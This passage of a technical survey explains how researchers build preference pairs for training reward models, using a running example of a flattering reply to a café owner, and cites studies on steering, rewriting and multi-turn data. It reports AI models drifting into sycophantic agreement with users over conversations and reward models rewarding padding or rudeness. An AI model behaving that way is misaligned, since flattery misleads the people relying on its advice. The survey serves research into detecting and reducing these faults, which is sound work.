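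No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the relabelling test with a current model. Some recent developers use judges. For the Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), developers sampled four replies per prompt, had the open model gpt-oss-120b score them, and paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest. They didn't compare this method with labels by construction, so their choice isn't evidence that judges work better.

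*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) offers some support for each approach. Its experiments show that a policy can learn from the difference between two replies even when the chosen one is weak. RLCD depends on this, because it requires only that the positive reply be better than the negative one. The paper also cites earlier work on pairs of wrong answers, in which labels from a GPT-4 judge did better than the other kinds of label tested.

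Current models are far better judges than a 30-billion-parameter model from 2023, so a judge's label is probably now the safer choice for overall quality. This is less clear for a single trait, because a judge may favor the café reply that gives better advice when the developer wanted it to compare only flattery. A label based on the instructions at least records which reply was supposed to flatter.

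### Steering one reply or both

Butcher (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO*, combines opposed instructions with DPO. He adds a style instruction to a prompt, generates a reply, and then trains the policy as if the reply had come from the plain prompt. The policy learns to use the style by default, without being told to. He compares three ways of making a pair:

| Name used here | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
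|---|---|---|
| Encourage | Written with the desired style | Written without a style instruction |
| Discourage | Written without a style instruction | Written with the undesired style |
| Contrast | Written with the desired style | Written with the undesired style |

The experiments were small, with 1,000 samples each and a model of 7 billion parameters. One aimed to keep names and places out of news summaries. The original model mentioned 4.37 names and places on average, and 1.25 when told not to. Without any instruction, the trained model averaged 0.20 after training on "encourage" pairs and 0.60 after training on "contrast" pairs. Butcher had expected the undesired style to add little, because the model mentioned names anyway.

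Training a model to prefer replies written under the instruction "Be unbiased" worked much worse than training it to reject deliberately biased replies. On a test of social bias where higher scores are better, the original model scored 61.7%. The first method, which used "Encourage" pairs, lowered this to 59.4% and cut a common-sense reasoning score from 81.8% to 61.4%. The second used "Discourage" pairs, whose rejected replies came from an instruction to answer with a subtle bias. It raised the bias score to 66.9% without hurting reasoning. Butcher suggests that models follow abstract positive instructions poorly and produce bad examples more easily. For flattery, this would favour pairing an ordinary reply with a flattering one, which also avoids having to define a properly unflattering reply.

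Another of Butcher's experiments did spell out the desired behaviour. The desired style was "Be highly critical, pointing out flaws and weaknesses", and the undesired style was "Be sycophantic. Be positive and supportive." The trained model's summary of Butcher's own abstract included the criticism "questionable assumptions and incomplete details". The model had learned to criticise rather than just to avoid flattery.

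He also reverses the method to make a model ignore an instruction. DPO treats both replies as answers to the prompt containing the unwanted instruction, and the chosen reply is the one written without that instruction. The model that left out names still gave 1.78 on average when a user asked for them, and this training reduced the figure to 0.32. For a preference model, the prompt stored with a pair matters as much as the replies. If the instruction to flatter stayed in the prompt, marking the flattering reply as rejected would teach the model to penalise replies that do as the user asked.

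### Asking for a score out of ten

Opposed instructions normally ask for more of a trait in one reply and less in the other. For finer control, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, specify the score each reply should deserve. In the first round, one prompt requests a "top-notch" reply that deserves 10 out of 10, and the other requests a "good" reply that deserves 3. They train the policy on these pairs, use the new policy to write the next round, and raise the lower score to 5 and then to 7 or 9 (the paper gives both). The two replies in each pair become harder to tell apart as the policy improves.

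A separate preference model confirmed that replies were better on average when the prompt requested a higher score. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's replies with a reference model's, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.4% after the first round to 25.9% after the third. When the researchers kept the lower requested score at 3 throughout, the win rate ended at 23.7%. When the policy judged its own replies instead, it reached 19.7%. As a judge, the 7-billion-parameter model gave about 80% of replies the same mark, 4 out of 5, so it had little basis for choosing between them. This fits the relabelling test, where a small model was also better at writing contrasting replies than at judging them.

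The model sometimes included the score in its reply, writing something like "here is a 10-score answer" before answering. The researchers removed such replies with a text filter. Without one, the preference model or policy could learn to favor the announcement. A developer could apply the same numerical scale to flattery and narrow the gap between the two replies in the same way. But Xu and colleagues tested only overall quality, and a reply the model generates as 3 out of 10 for flattery may not rate a 3 from a person.

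### Several kinds of contrast at once

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PopAlign*, argue that a model learns too narrowly from only one kind of contrast. They generated pairs in six ways and labelled them all by construction. To check the labels, they counted how often the choices of GPT-4 and PairRM, a published preference model that compares replies side by side, matched the intended ones on 200 samples.

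| What produces the better and worse reply | GPT-4 agrees | PairRM agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed descriptions, as in RLCD | 75.5% | 56.5% |
| Good and bad example replies in the prompt | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| The model first thinks about what would make this reply good or bad | 91.5% | 85.5% |
| A 34-billion and a 6-billion-parameter model | 88.0% | 73.0% |
| A higher- and a lower-ranked model of similar size | 84.0% | 65.5% |
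| A revised reply and its first draft | 55.5% | 50.5% |

GPT-4 classified about a quarter of the RLCD-style labels as wrong. This is a serious problem for a method whose main attraction is clean labels, and it weakens the assumption in Shen and colleagues' formula that the instructions work. Butcher's results suggest that a concrete instruction to praise the café plan might fail less often than a general one to be good or bad, but the table doesn't compare the two.

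Letting the model think first worked best. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fixed description produces the same contrast every time, whereas thinking first lets the model fit the contrast to the question. The model might note that a bad answer about the café would ignore the rent, and then write an answer that ignores it. The researchers remove these thoughts before training because they would reveal the label. Revising a draft barely beat chance. When the first draft was already good, the model tended to add detail and length, which made the "better" reply worse.

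With all six kinds of pair, PopAlign's DPO-trained policy agreed with 70.3% of the labels in held-out UltraFeedback data, compared with 62.3% for RLCD and 53.2% for AI feedback. A preference model trained on the dataset's original labels agreed with 68.1%. A language model labelled UltraFeedback, so these figures measure agreement with another AI system rather than with people. PopAlign also makes six pairs for each prompt, so part of its gain may come from having more data.

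Results on the policies' replies were less one-sided. With GPT models as judges, the RLCD policy won 47.2% of comparisons against PopAlign on helpfulness but only 35.9% on harmlessness. The policy trained on AI feedback won 34.5% and 49.5%, respectively. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote and judged the data, so these results fit the earlier finding that RLCD loses its advantage on harmlessness as judges improve, though the replies differed as well as the labels.

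The accuracy figures can mislead anyone trying to isolate one trait. A 34-billion-parameter model usually writes a better reply than a 6-billion-parameter one, so the label is fairly reliable, but the two replies may differ in knowledge, length, tone and advice all at once. PopAlign is meant to improve overall quality, so these differences are useful there. A developer studying flattery would probably do better to use the same model for both replies and let it think first about how to flatter.

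### Steering by activations

An instruction works through the text that the model reads. Activation steering works on the numbers inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, and many traits seem to correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers. To find the direction for flattery, a researcher runs the model on flattering and plain examples and subtracts the averages:

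v = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

While the model writes a new reply, the researcher adds a multiple of this steering vector at each step:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

λ sets the strength of the push toward the trait, and a negative λ pushes away from it. Suppose a toy model had only two activations in a layer, where real models have thousands, and they averaged (3, 1) for flattering examples and (1, 2) for plain ones. Then *v* would be (2, −1), and a λ of 0.5 would change activations of (4, 4) to (5, 3.5).

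Opposed instructions are still useful for finding the direction. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, computed from replies a model wrote when told to show the trait and when told to avoid it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) uses this procedure for users' writing preferences. A powerful model wrote the questions, but smaller open models had to write the replies because the researchers needed access to their activations. A developer who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't steer it this way.

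Once the vector exists, the developer can use the same plain prompt for both replies and change only λ. The prompt then has no added instruction that could leak into the text, and λ can take any value, whereas an instruction such as "somewhat flattering" leaves the amount to the model. The vector can also have off-target effects, because it contains whatever differed on average between the two sets of examples. If the flattering examples were also longer, adding *v* may make the reply longer too.

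### Steered replies as training data

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steered replies make good training data. The researchers trained safety detectors rather than preference models. These detectors are classifiers that flag replies for hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity or unfaithfulness to a supplied text. The researchers computed each steering vector from 128 randomly matched pairs of good and bad examples, using four methods, including the difference of means.

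They then replaced the bad replies in the original training data with steered ones and kept the good replies. For comparison, they made another dataset for which they prompted a model to write the bad replies. The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random bad reply as worse than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test replies were real examples from the original datasets.

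| Fault | Original bad replies | Prompted replies | Best steered replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

Steering beat prompting on three of the four faults, but the last column compares the best of 28 steering settings for each fault with a single set of prompted replies. Of all 136 settings, including some that steered only one layer, just 41 beat prompting. For sycophancy, 8 of 28 did. Even with the best synthetic replies, the sycophancy detector performed much worse than the one trained on the original data.

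Choosing λ was the main difficulty. Stronger steering brought out more of the fault but made the text less coherent and usually made the replies more alike. For hallucination, with the plain difference of means, the detector scored 0.988 at a λ of 0.4 and 0.645 at a λ of 1. Replies that showed sycophancy or unfaithfulness most clearly tended to produce worse detectors, so how much of the fault appears is not enough to judge steering by. Deshpande and colleagues recommend a combined measure of success, coherence and diversity, although its correlation with detector performance was moderate at best when they steered every layer.

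Steering also changed reply length. As λ rose, replies from the 7-billion-parameter model mostly became shorter, while those from a 32-billion-parameter model became longer. The smaller model gave the better balance of success, coherence and diversity overall, but the researchers tested only one family of models.

No one appears to have published a preference model trained on pairs of activation-steered replies. Several projects come close:

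- *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses pairs of replies that do and don't express a value to compute steering vectors, and expands them into longer replies for DPO. The steered replies don't become training data.
- *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) takes about 260,000 existing preference pairs and uses a trait's vector to alter the DPO loss, according to how strongly each reply activates that direction.
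- *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) steers the model that does the scoring, with activations taken from a few examples of correct judgements.

The detector results suggest how such a preference model could go wrong. If the chosen reply were ordinary and the rejected one strongly steered towards flattery, the preference model could lower its loss by penalising clumsy or repetitive text, without learning anything about flattery. Steering both replies by the same amount in opposite directions might degrade them more evenly, but it wouldn't ensure that they stayed the same length or that both still warned the man about selling cold soup in winter.

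## Rewriting an existing reply and finding unintended changes

Editing a finished reply to make a second one keeps more the same between them than writing both from scratch. For example, the café reply's warning about winter stays unless the edit removes it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) point out in *RATE* that Butcher's separately generated replies lack this safeguard.

Editing an existing reply keeps its mistakes along with its good advice. It can also introduce unintended changes, because language models tend to tidy any text they edit.

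### Making a rewrite and checking it

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Write an instruction that names the trait and what must stay the same. For the café reply, this could be "Make this more flattering, but keep the figures, the warning about winter, the advice and the length."
2. Have a language model edit the reply.
3. Check that the trait changed.
4. Check that nothing else did.

The rewriting instruction usually takes several attempts to get right. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make replies more positive, more negative, longer or shorter and to change nothing else. When a reply was a question, the model often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to answer questions. The prompt in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* lists the elements to change and forbids other changes.

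The third step can fail when an edit is incomplete. One film reviewer wrote that a film was the worst he had seen and that he was kind enough to give it 2 instead of 1. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but left the rating at 2. *iFlip* (2026) reports that earlier automatic editors often changed only some mentions of a feature. The step can also fail when the trait makes no sense for the reply. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, GPT-4o produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

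The fourth step is harder, since the developer may not know what to look for. Lamparth and colleagues list features that sway preference models, including length, agreement with the user, overconfidence, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. A short program can compare length and whitespace, but checking facts and advice takes a person or another model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus changes or removes signs of a person's gender in a text, and Claude Sonnet judges the result, seeing only the original, the rewrite and the target. The researchers discard rewrites that fail. For mathematics problems, they replace or delete one sentence that states an opinion, so those edits are exact.

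A smaller edit is less likely to make unintended changes, but it is also less likely to work. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to edit a description of a person so that the model's own prediction of the person's income would change. On average, 97% of the edits worked when they could be any size, but only 36% did when they had to be as small as possible. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) had better results using a model to insert faults into papers. Human annotators found that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness as intended and 79.4% changed no more than necessary.

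### Measuring the effect of a trait

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, measures how much a preference model's score depends on a trait. The quantity it estimates is the average treatment effect:

average treatment effect = average of (score of a reply with the trait − score of the same reply without it)

Here "the same reply" means one that is identical except for the trait. A dataset normally contains only one version of a reply, either with the trait or without it. The naive method compares the average score of replies that have the trait with the average score of those that don't. This mixes the trait's effect with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it.

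A rewrite can supply the missing version, but usually an imperfect one:

rewrite error = score of the rewrite − score of the perfect counterfactual

No one can calculate this error directly, because no one has the perfect counterfactual. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the reply a second time, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites.

They show why with a trait that shouldn't matter at all, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start with a consonant and rewrite the result to start with a vowel again. One review went through these versions:

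| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | Great to see some of my favorite stars | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | It was great to see some of my favorite stars | Yes | −5.6 |

When GPT-4o rewrote the reply, it also corrected the typos, which it had not been told to do. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore gives an apparent effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for opening with a vowel. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither contains typos.

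For a dataset, RATE rewrites every reply twice, subtracts the score of the version without the trait from the score of the version with it, and averages the results. It can also average separately over replies that originally had the trait and replies that didn't, and these two averages can differ substantially. A developer who plans to add flattery to plain replies would care more about the second average.

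### Why the errors cancel, and when they don't

The method depends on two assumptions. One is that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the trait as when it removes it. It doesn't have to make the same change every time. The other is that the score is a sum of two separate parts:

score = *f*(trait and features that rewriting never changes) + *g*(features that rewriting may change)

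For a reply that has the trait at first, the two comparisons then work out as follows:

single rewrite = effect of the trait + *g*(original) − *g*(first rewrite)

double rewrite = effect of the trait + *g*(second rewrite) − *g*(first rewrite)

Under the first assumption, *g* has the same average for both rewrites, so the last two terms of the double rewrite cancel when averaged over many replies. The corresponding terms in the single rewrite need not cancel, because the original never went through the editor.

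One of the samples published with RATE shows how the first assumption can fail. A reply listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. When GPT-4o was told to make the reply negative, it changed this to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When told to make it positive again, it restored the meaning, and the score rose to 0.109. From the two rewrites, RATE estimates that sentiment has an effect of 0.070, but much of this may be a penalty for contradicting the facts. The contradiction appears only in the negative version, so a second rewrite can't cancel it out. Likewise, if an editor drops the warning about winter whenever it adds flattery and restores it whenever it removes flattery, RATE will count the missing warning as part of flattery's effect.

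In its mathematical form, the first assumption also rules out changes that build up from one rewrite to the next. Suppose each rewrite, in either direction, shortens a reply by a tenth. A 200-word reply becomes 180 words after the first rewrite and 162 after the second, so the two rewrites still differ by 18 words.

The second assumption fails if the preference model weighs the trait differently depending on the other features. Suppose flattery adds 1 point to a tidy reply but only 0.2 to one full of typos. If every original reply is full of typos and the editor fixes them in both rewrites, RATE will give an effect of 1, although the true effect for the original replies is 0.2.

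Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under these assumptions. They say the proof is meant to show that the approach can work at all. A developer still has to check whether the assumptions are reasonable for a particular trait and editor.

### Tests with known answers

The vowel experiment is one test of RATE, since the true effect of starting a review with a vowel should be close to zero. As the researchers added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near it. The single-rewrite error has opposite signs for reviews that start with and without a vowel, so it can cancel out when both groups are the same size and have equally many typos, but the experiment added typos to only one group.

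A second test replaced the preference model with a classifier that scores how positive a text is, since length should barely affect that score. The researchers selected film reviews so that length and positivity were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of length's effect changed a great deal. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but became steadily more negative, and RATE's estimate hardly changed.

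The third test measured the effect of helpfulness on a real preference model. The true effect was unknown, but it shouldn't change when researchers merely select different replies. As they selected more complex helpful replies, the naive estimate rose, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant. The double rewrite's estimate changed less than the single rewrite's.

These are good tests of whether RATE can ignore correlations in the source replies. They are weaker tests of how it handles off-target changes that depend on the direction of the edit, because changing a review's first letter is unlikely to change its facts as well. A test with flattery would be harder, and no one knows its right answer in advance.

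The second rewrite adds little to the cost. Producing two rewrites of each of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. Kaushik and colleagues paid far more for human edits.

### How much preference models favour length

Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several of the best preference models of the time. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller effect for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known bias towards long replies may be mainly an artefact of the naive method.

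Another of their samples makes this plausible. A reply about the history of shooting games began in lower case, with the word "first" typed twice. GPT-4o made it longer and tidier, and the score rose from 0.117 to 0.155. GPT-4o then shortened the new version, which stayed tidy and scored 0.147. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would give an estimated length effect of 0.038, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.007.

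A wrong measurement can lead a developer to correct the wrong thing. One of the preference models was designed to fix several biases in another, including a bias towards length. By RATE's estimates, this model reduced the length bias less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five strong preference models. The two findings are compatible, since an effect can be smaller than the naive method suggests and still cause trouble. The size of the effect also depends on whether the editor lengthens a reply with useful detail or just padding.

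### Using rewritten pairs for training

Reber and colleagues built RATE to measure finished preference models and did not train one on its pairs. Its correction works on average, but individual pairs can still contain unintended changes. A few bad pairs can have little effect on an average over thousands, but a preference model trains on each pair separately.

One bad pair started with a summary of a conversation about treatments for anxiety. GPT-4o was told to make the summary less helpful and wrote "There are pills and talking." It was then told to make that more helpful, but the original content was gone, so it asked the user for more details about pills. The original and the two rewrites scored 0.164, 0.047 and 0.040, so in the comparison between the rewrites, helpfulness lowered the score slightly. One such pair would barely affect a large average, but if it were used for training with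 the label taken from the rewrite instruction, the irrelevant question would be marked as the better reply.

The first assumption still matters for making good training data, but the second isn't needed because it describes how an existing preference model adds up its score. Off-target changes that are equally likely in both versions can't help a preference model predict which version is chosen, at least across a large dataset. But if the flattering version always loses the warning about winter, the model can learn to score replies by whether they include the warning.

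Pairing an original with a single rewrite has the same drawback as pairing an ordinary reply with a steered one. If the rewrite is always the rejected reply, the preference model could learn to penalise the editor's tidy text instead of the flattery. A double rewrite sends both versions through the editor, one of them twice. The developer can balance this by starting half the pairs from flattering replies, so that the twice-edited reply is the chosen one in only half the pairs.

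The second rewrite also serves as a check for unintended changes. If rewriting changed only the trait, the second rewrites should have about the same range of scores as the originals. When Reber and colleagues rewrote replies for sentiment, the scores shifted, which revealed off-target changes. This check misses changes that don't affect the preference model's scores and changes that the second rewrite undoes, such as "able" to "unable". A developer still needs to compare the two versions of each pair directly.

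### Why removing a trait can be harder

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to propose behaviours that might explain why a preference model scored one reply above another, such as answering the question before giving any context. They test a proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scored reply and removing it from the higher-scored one. If the proposal is right, the first reply's score should rise and the second's should fall.

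Before any editing, a language model decides whether each reply shows the behaviour and quotes a few short phrases as evidence. The researchers keep a behaviour only if it is clear in the higher-scored reply and absent or much weaker in the other. An editor then changes the text around those phrases. It is instructed not to correct mistakes or rewrite unrelated sentences, and it may return nothing if no small edit would work.

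On 50 pairs of replies, two models graded the edits produced by this evidence-guided method and by a direct instruction to add or remove the behaviour. A grade of 10 means the edit made the intended change and preserved the rest of the reply.

| Method | Graded by | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Evidence-guided | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
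| Direct instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Evidence-guided | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

Direct instructions already worked well for adding a behaviour but clearly less well for removing one, where the evidence helped much more. GPT-5-mini graded its own rewrites, but the other model's grades show the same pattern. The guided method's advantage could come partly from excluding unclear cases. The grades also don't distinguish direct removals that left some of the behaviour behind from those that changed too much else.

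Two edits from the paper, both to replies to the question "Why can cattle fly?", suggest why removing a behaviour is difficult. To make one reply answer the question directly, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start and left the rest unchanged, including a muddled sentence about cattle having wings. The other reply already opened with the answer, so to remove that behaviour the editor had to move the answer to the end and rebuild the sentences around it.

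Adding a trait can take one new sentence, but removing it means finding every trace and deciding what to put in its place. If a reply praises the café owner's plan, courage and careful saving, the editor has to deal with all three and decide whether "five months' rent is a good start" is flattery or information. The instructions in He et al. also set a higher standard for removal, since the behaviour must no longer be clearly present, whereas an addition only has to make it stronger.

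A trait is easy to remove when it is confined to one sentence. In another of their examples, the editor only had to delete a closing suggestion that the user say which kind of wave he meant. Adding a trait can be harder than removing it when the trait requires knowledge. For example, an editor can make any correct reply less accurate, but it can't always correct a wrong one.

He and colleagues also used rewriting to make training data. They kept the reply that people had preferred and added an unwanted behaviour, such as padding, to the rejected one. GPT-4o then checked that the preferred reply was still better and that only the rewritten reply showed the behaviour. For one preference model, the researchers tried six behaviours on 500 pairs each. Only 775 of the 3,000 attempts passed this check and met a length limit.

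They mixed the surviving pairs with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and trained the model further. The model's score on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial features mislead a preference model, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data alone raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't require rewritten replies. Accuracy on a general test fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%. The two replies in each pair differed in content from the start, so training on them teaches a preference model to favour substance over padding but doesn't isolate the effect of padding.

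### Searching for edits that change a verdict

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) edits replies to find out what would reverse a preference model's choice. The researchers use 15 attributes, including correctness, verbosity and appropriateness. For each attribute, GPT-4o lists the relevant words in a reply, then uses them to rewrite the reply, making the preferred reply worse or the other reply better. The researchers then check whether the preference model's choice changes.

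The researchers found at least one edit to each reply that flipped the verdict in 69% and 80% of comparisons in two datasets of short replies, and in 33% in a dataset of long ones. With two less targeted methods, the figure was at most 26%. For the long replies, making the preferred reply worse flipped the verdict in 83% of comparisons, but making the other reply better did so in only 39%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how tightly to restrict the editor. These are the results for one of the datasets of short replies, where larger distances mean bigger changes:

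| Where GPT-4o could make changes | Comparisons with flips on both sides | Distance in wording | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the listed words | 49% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Centred on the listed words | 68% | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Anywhere | 64% | 0.81 | 0.48 |

On the other two datasets, removing the restriction produced as many flips as the middle option or slightly more, again with bigger changes. Pointing an editor to the relevant words while letting it adjust the surrounding text seems a sensible compromise, but a distance of 0.65 is still a lot of rewording for replies of a few sentences.

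Some edits were very small. When asked to make a reply less appropriate, GPT-4o often turned questions like "What do you mean?" into "What the hell do you mean?" The researchers tested five preference models on 110 such pairs. The worst model preferred the rude version 75% of the time, and the best, which has 8 billion parameters, 15%. Since almost nothing else changed, preferring the rude version is fairly clear evidence of a fault.

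If editing a reply reverses the preference model's choice, a developer can't tell from the reversal alone which reply is better. The reversal is correct if, for example, the edit made a safe reply dangerous. Jiang and colleagues suggest having a person or a language model label the new pairs before anyone trains on them.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search specifically for the preference model's mistakes. They object that a method like Jiang and colleagues' requires a developer to know in advance which attributes matter, and report that it was poor at finding good replies with wrongly low scores. Their own method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained to give good replies. At each step, it chooses from the policy's most likely next words, favouring those that lower the preference model's score. This should produce a good reply that the preference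 model underrates. To find overrated bad replies, they reverse the process, using a policy trained on swapped labels.

REFORM adds the mistakes to the training data with the correct labels and trains a new preference model. The new model was less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspellings on average, though not by capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. REFORM writes new replies instead of editing old ones, so its pairs are better for repairing a preference model's general weaknesses than for teaching it about one trait.

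### Answering a slightly different question

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to produce a worse reply without asking a model for a bad one. The model answers the user's question normally, and this answer becomes the chosen reply. The model then writes a related question with a different meaning and answers it as well as it can. This second answer becomes the rejected reply to the original question.

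For the café owner, the altered question might be how to keep soup cold on a hot day. A good answer to that could be accurate, polite and the right length but useless to a man deciding whether to leave his job. This method mostly changes a reply's content, whereas a rewrite for flattery tries to change only its manner.

The researchers used the pairs to train a judge that writes out its reasoning before picking a reply. After one round of training, it scored 83.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of preference models and judges. When they instead told the model to write a bad answer to the original question, the judge scored 80.7%. One likely reason is that a deliberately bad answer is too easy to spot.

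Over five rounds, the judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 88.3% without any human labels. Its agreement with people rose much less on MT-Bench, another set of comparisons, from 77.8% to 78.9%. On a third set, it rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

A developer could adapt the method to flattery by changing the user's request. The model would write its best reply to someone who wants to be cheered on, and the developer would use it as the rejected reply to the man who asked for an opinion. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues didn't try this. The flattering reply might well leave out the warning about winter.

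## Steering a whole conversation over several turns

All the pairs described so far differ in a single reply, but some traits show up only over a longer conversation. Suppose the assistant has raised the five months' rent and the problem of winter with the man with the cold-soup café, and he answers that his friends all love the idea. The assistant says their enthusiasm is a good sign. He adds that winters are getting milder, and the assistant agrees that this could help. When he asks whether to sign the lease, it says yes. Each reply flatters him only a little, but together they reverse the assistant's original advice.

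*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports this kind of drift in five-turn conversations with simulated users. The model kept the same verdict throughout in only 31.5% of 289 conversations. When the simulated user took a side, the model's verdict differed from the user's at the start and matched it by the end in 44.0% of conversations. *SPINE* (2026) extends this kind of test to as many as 25 turns.

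Most preference data contain little information about such drift, because the two conversations in a pair are identical up to the last reply. *EngGPT2* (2026) made its multi-turn pairs this way. For each assistant message in a conversation, it kept the history and had a large and a small model regenerate that message. The labels compare two replies to the same history, so they never compare an assistant that held its position with one that gave way step by step.

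Training on mostly single-turn data can still change how a policy behaves over several turns. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a DPO dataset with no overt sycophantic agreement, in which only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The policy learned a tendency to give way when users pushed back, apparently from the model that wrote the chosen replies.

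People can label whole conversations, as they did for *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations with text and images. But comparing two long conversations takes much more time than comparing two replies, which makes the labels expensive.

### How MUSIC makes a pair

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, generate both conversations and label them by construction. The name stands for Multi-Step Instruction Contrast, and the method works as follows:

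1. Take a conversation from an existing preference dataset and cut it after a random turn.
2. Copy the part before the cut into two branches, one chosen and one rejected.
3. In each branch, have a language model play the user and write the next message.
4. In the chosen branch, have a model play the assistant and answer normally. In the rejected branch, have it write a related but different request and answer that instead.
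5. Add the user's message and the assistant's answer to the branch, and throw away the altered request.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for up to five turns, then pair the two branches.

MUSIC takes the altered request from Self-Taught Evaluators, described in the previous section, but uses it at every turn. If the café owner asks how many bowls he must sell to cover the rent, the altered request might be how to price a bowl. The rejected branch then contains his original question, followed by sensible advice on pricing. As with Butcher's style instructions, leaving the altered request in the record would make the label wrong.

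Li and colleagues started from Skywork, a public preference dataset made up mostly of single-turn pairs. After they removed conversations that were too long, they had about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 synthetic ones. They trained one preference model on both sets and another on the original pairs alone, both starting from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Both models got the same amount of training, 2,500 steps of 64 pairs each. This amounted to about 1.5 passes through the combined data for the first model and 2.2 passes through the original pairs for the second.

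### What the extra pairs improved

The researchers tested the preference models by having them choose replies in new conversations. At each of three turns, an assistant wrote 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations, presented in both orders. On both sets of opening prompts, it preferred the conversations guided by the model trained with MUSIC, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates.

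Gemini 1.5 Pro also generated both sides of the training conversations and simulated the user in the test. The preference model may therefore have learned Gemini's standards for a good conversation. No people rated the results, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models may miss some human preferences.

RewardBench provides a separate check, because its labels don't come from Gemini's verdicts on these conversations. It mostly tests single replies:

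| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 85.7% | 91.9% | 83.8% | 88.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork and MUSIC | 87.2% | 91.6% | 85.1% | 89.7% | 82.5% |

Reasoning accounts for about two-thirds of the overall gain. Li and colleagues didn't expect this and suggest that coherent conversations help a preference model assess reasoning steps. The altered requests could also explain it, since they had already helped train judges of single replies. The researchers didn't train a model on pairs with the same contrast in the last turn only, so it is unclear how much the extra turns helped.

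Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, improved a policy's multi-turn replies using pairs of conversations that differed only in the last reply. To make these conversations, they had GPT-4.1 write user messages related to an existing prompt and placed them before it. To test the policy, they compared its replies at the end of a conversation with its replies to the same request asked alone. Adding 10,000 of the longer conversations to the DPO data raised the win rate of the multi-turn replies from 35.0% to 41.2%, where 50% would mean the longer conversation did no harm. GPT-4.1 was also the judge. The test measured general quality, so a slow drift into flattery may still require pairs that differ over several turns.

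MUSIC's chosen and rejected conversations also differ in general quality, because the rejected assistant answers the wrong question. A developer could adapt MUSIC by replacing the altered request with a hidden instruction to flatter, perhaps one that gets stronger each turn. Li and colleagues didn't try this, and it would make the simulated user's behaviour much more important.

### When the simulated user changes too

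In MUSIC, the simulated user sees only one branch at a time, so the user's messages in the two branches can differ from the first simulated turn onward. A café owner who asked about bowls and got advice on prices may well repeat his question. The preference model reads the whole conversation, so it could lower its loss by penalising conversations in which users repeat themselves, regardless of what the assistant did.

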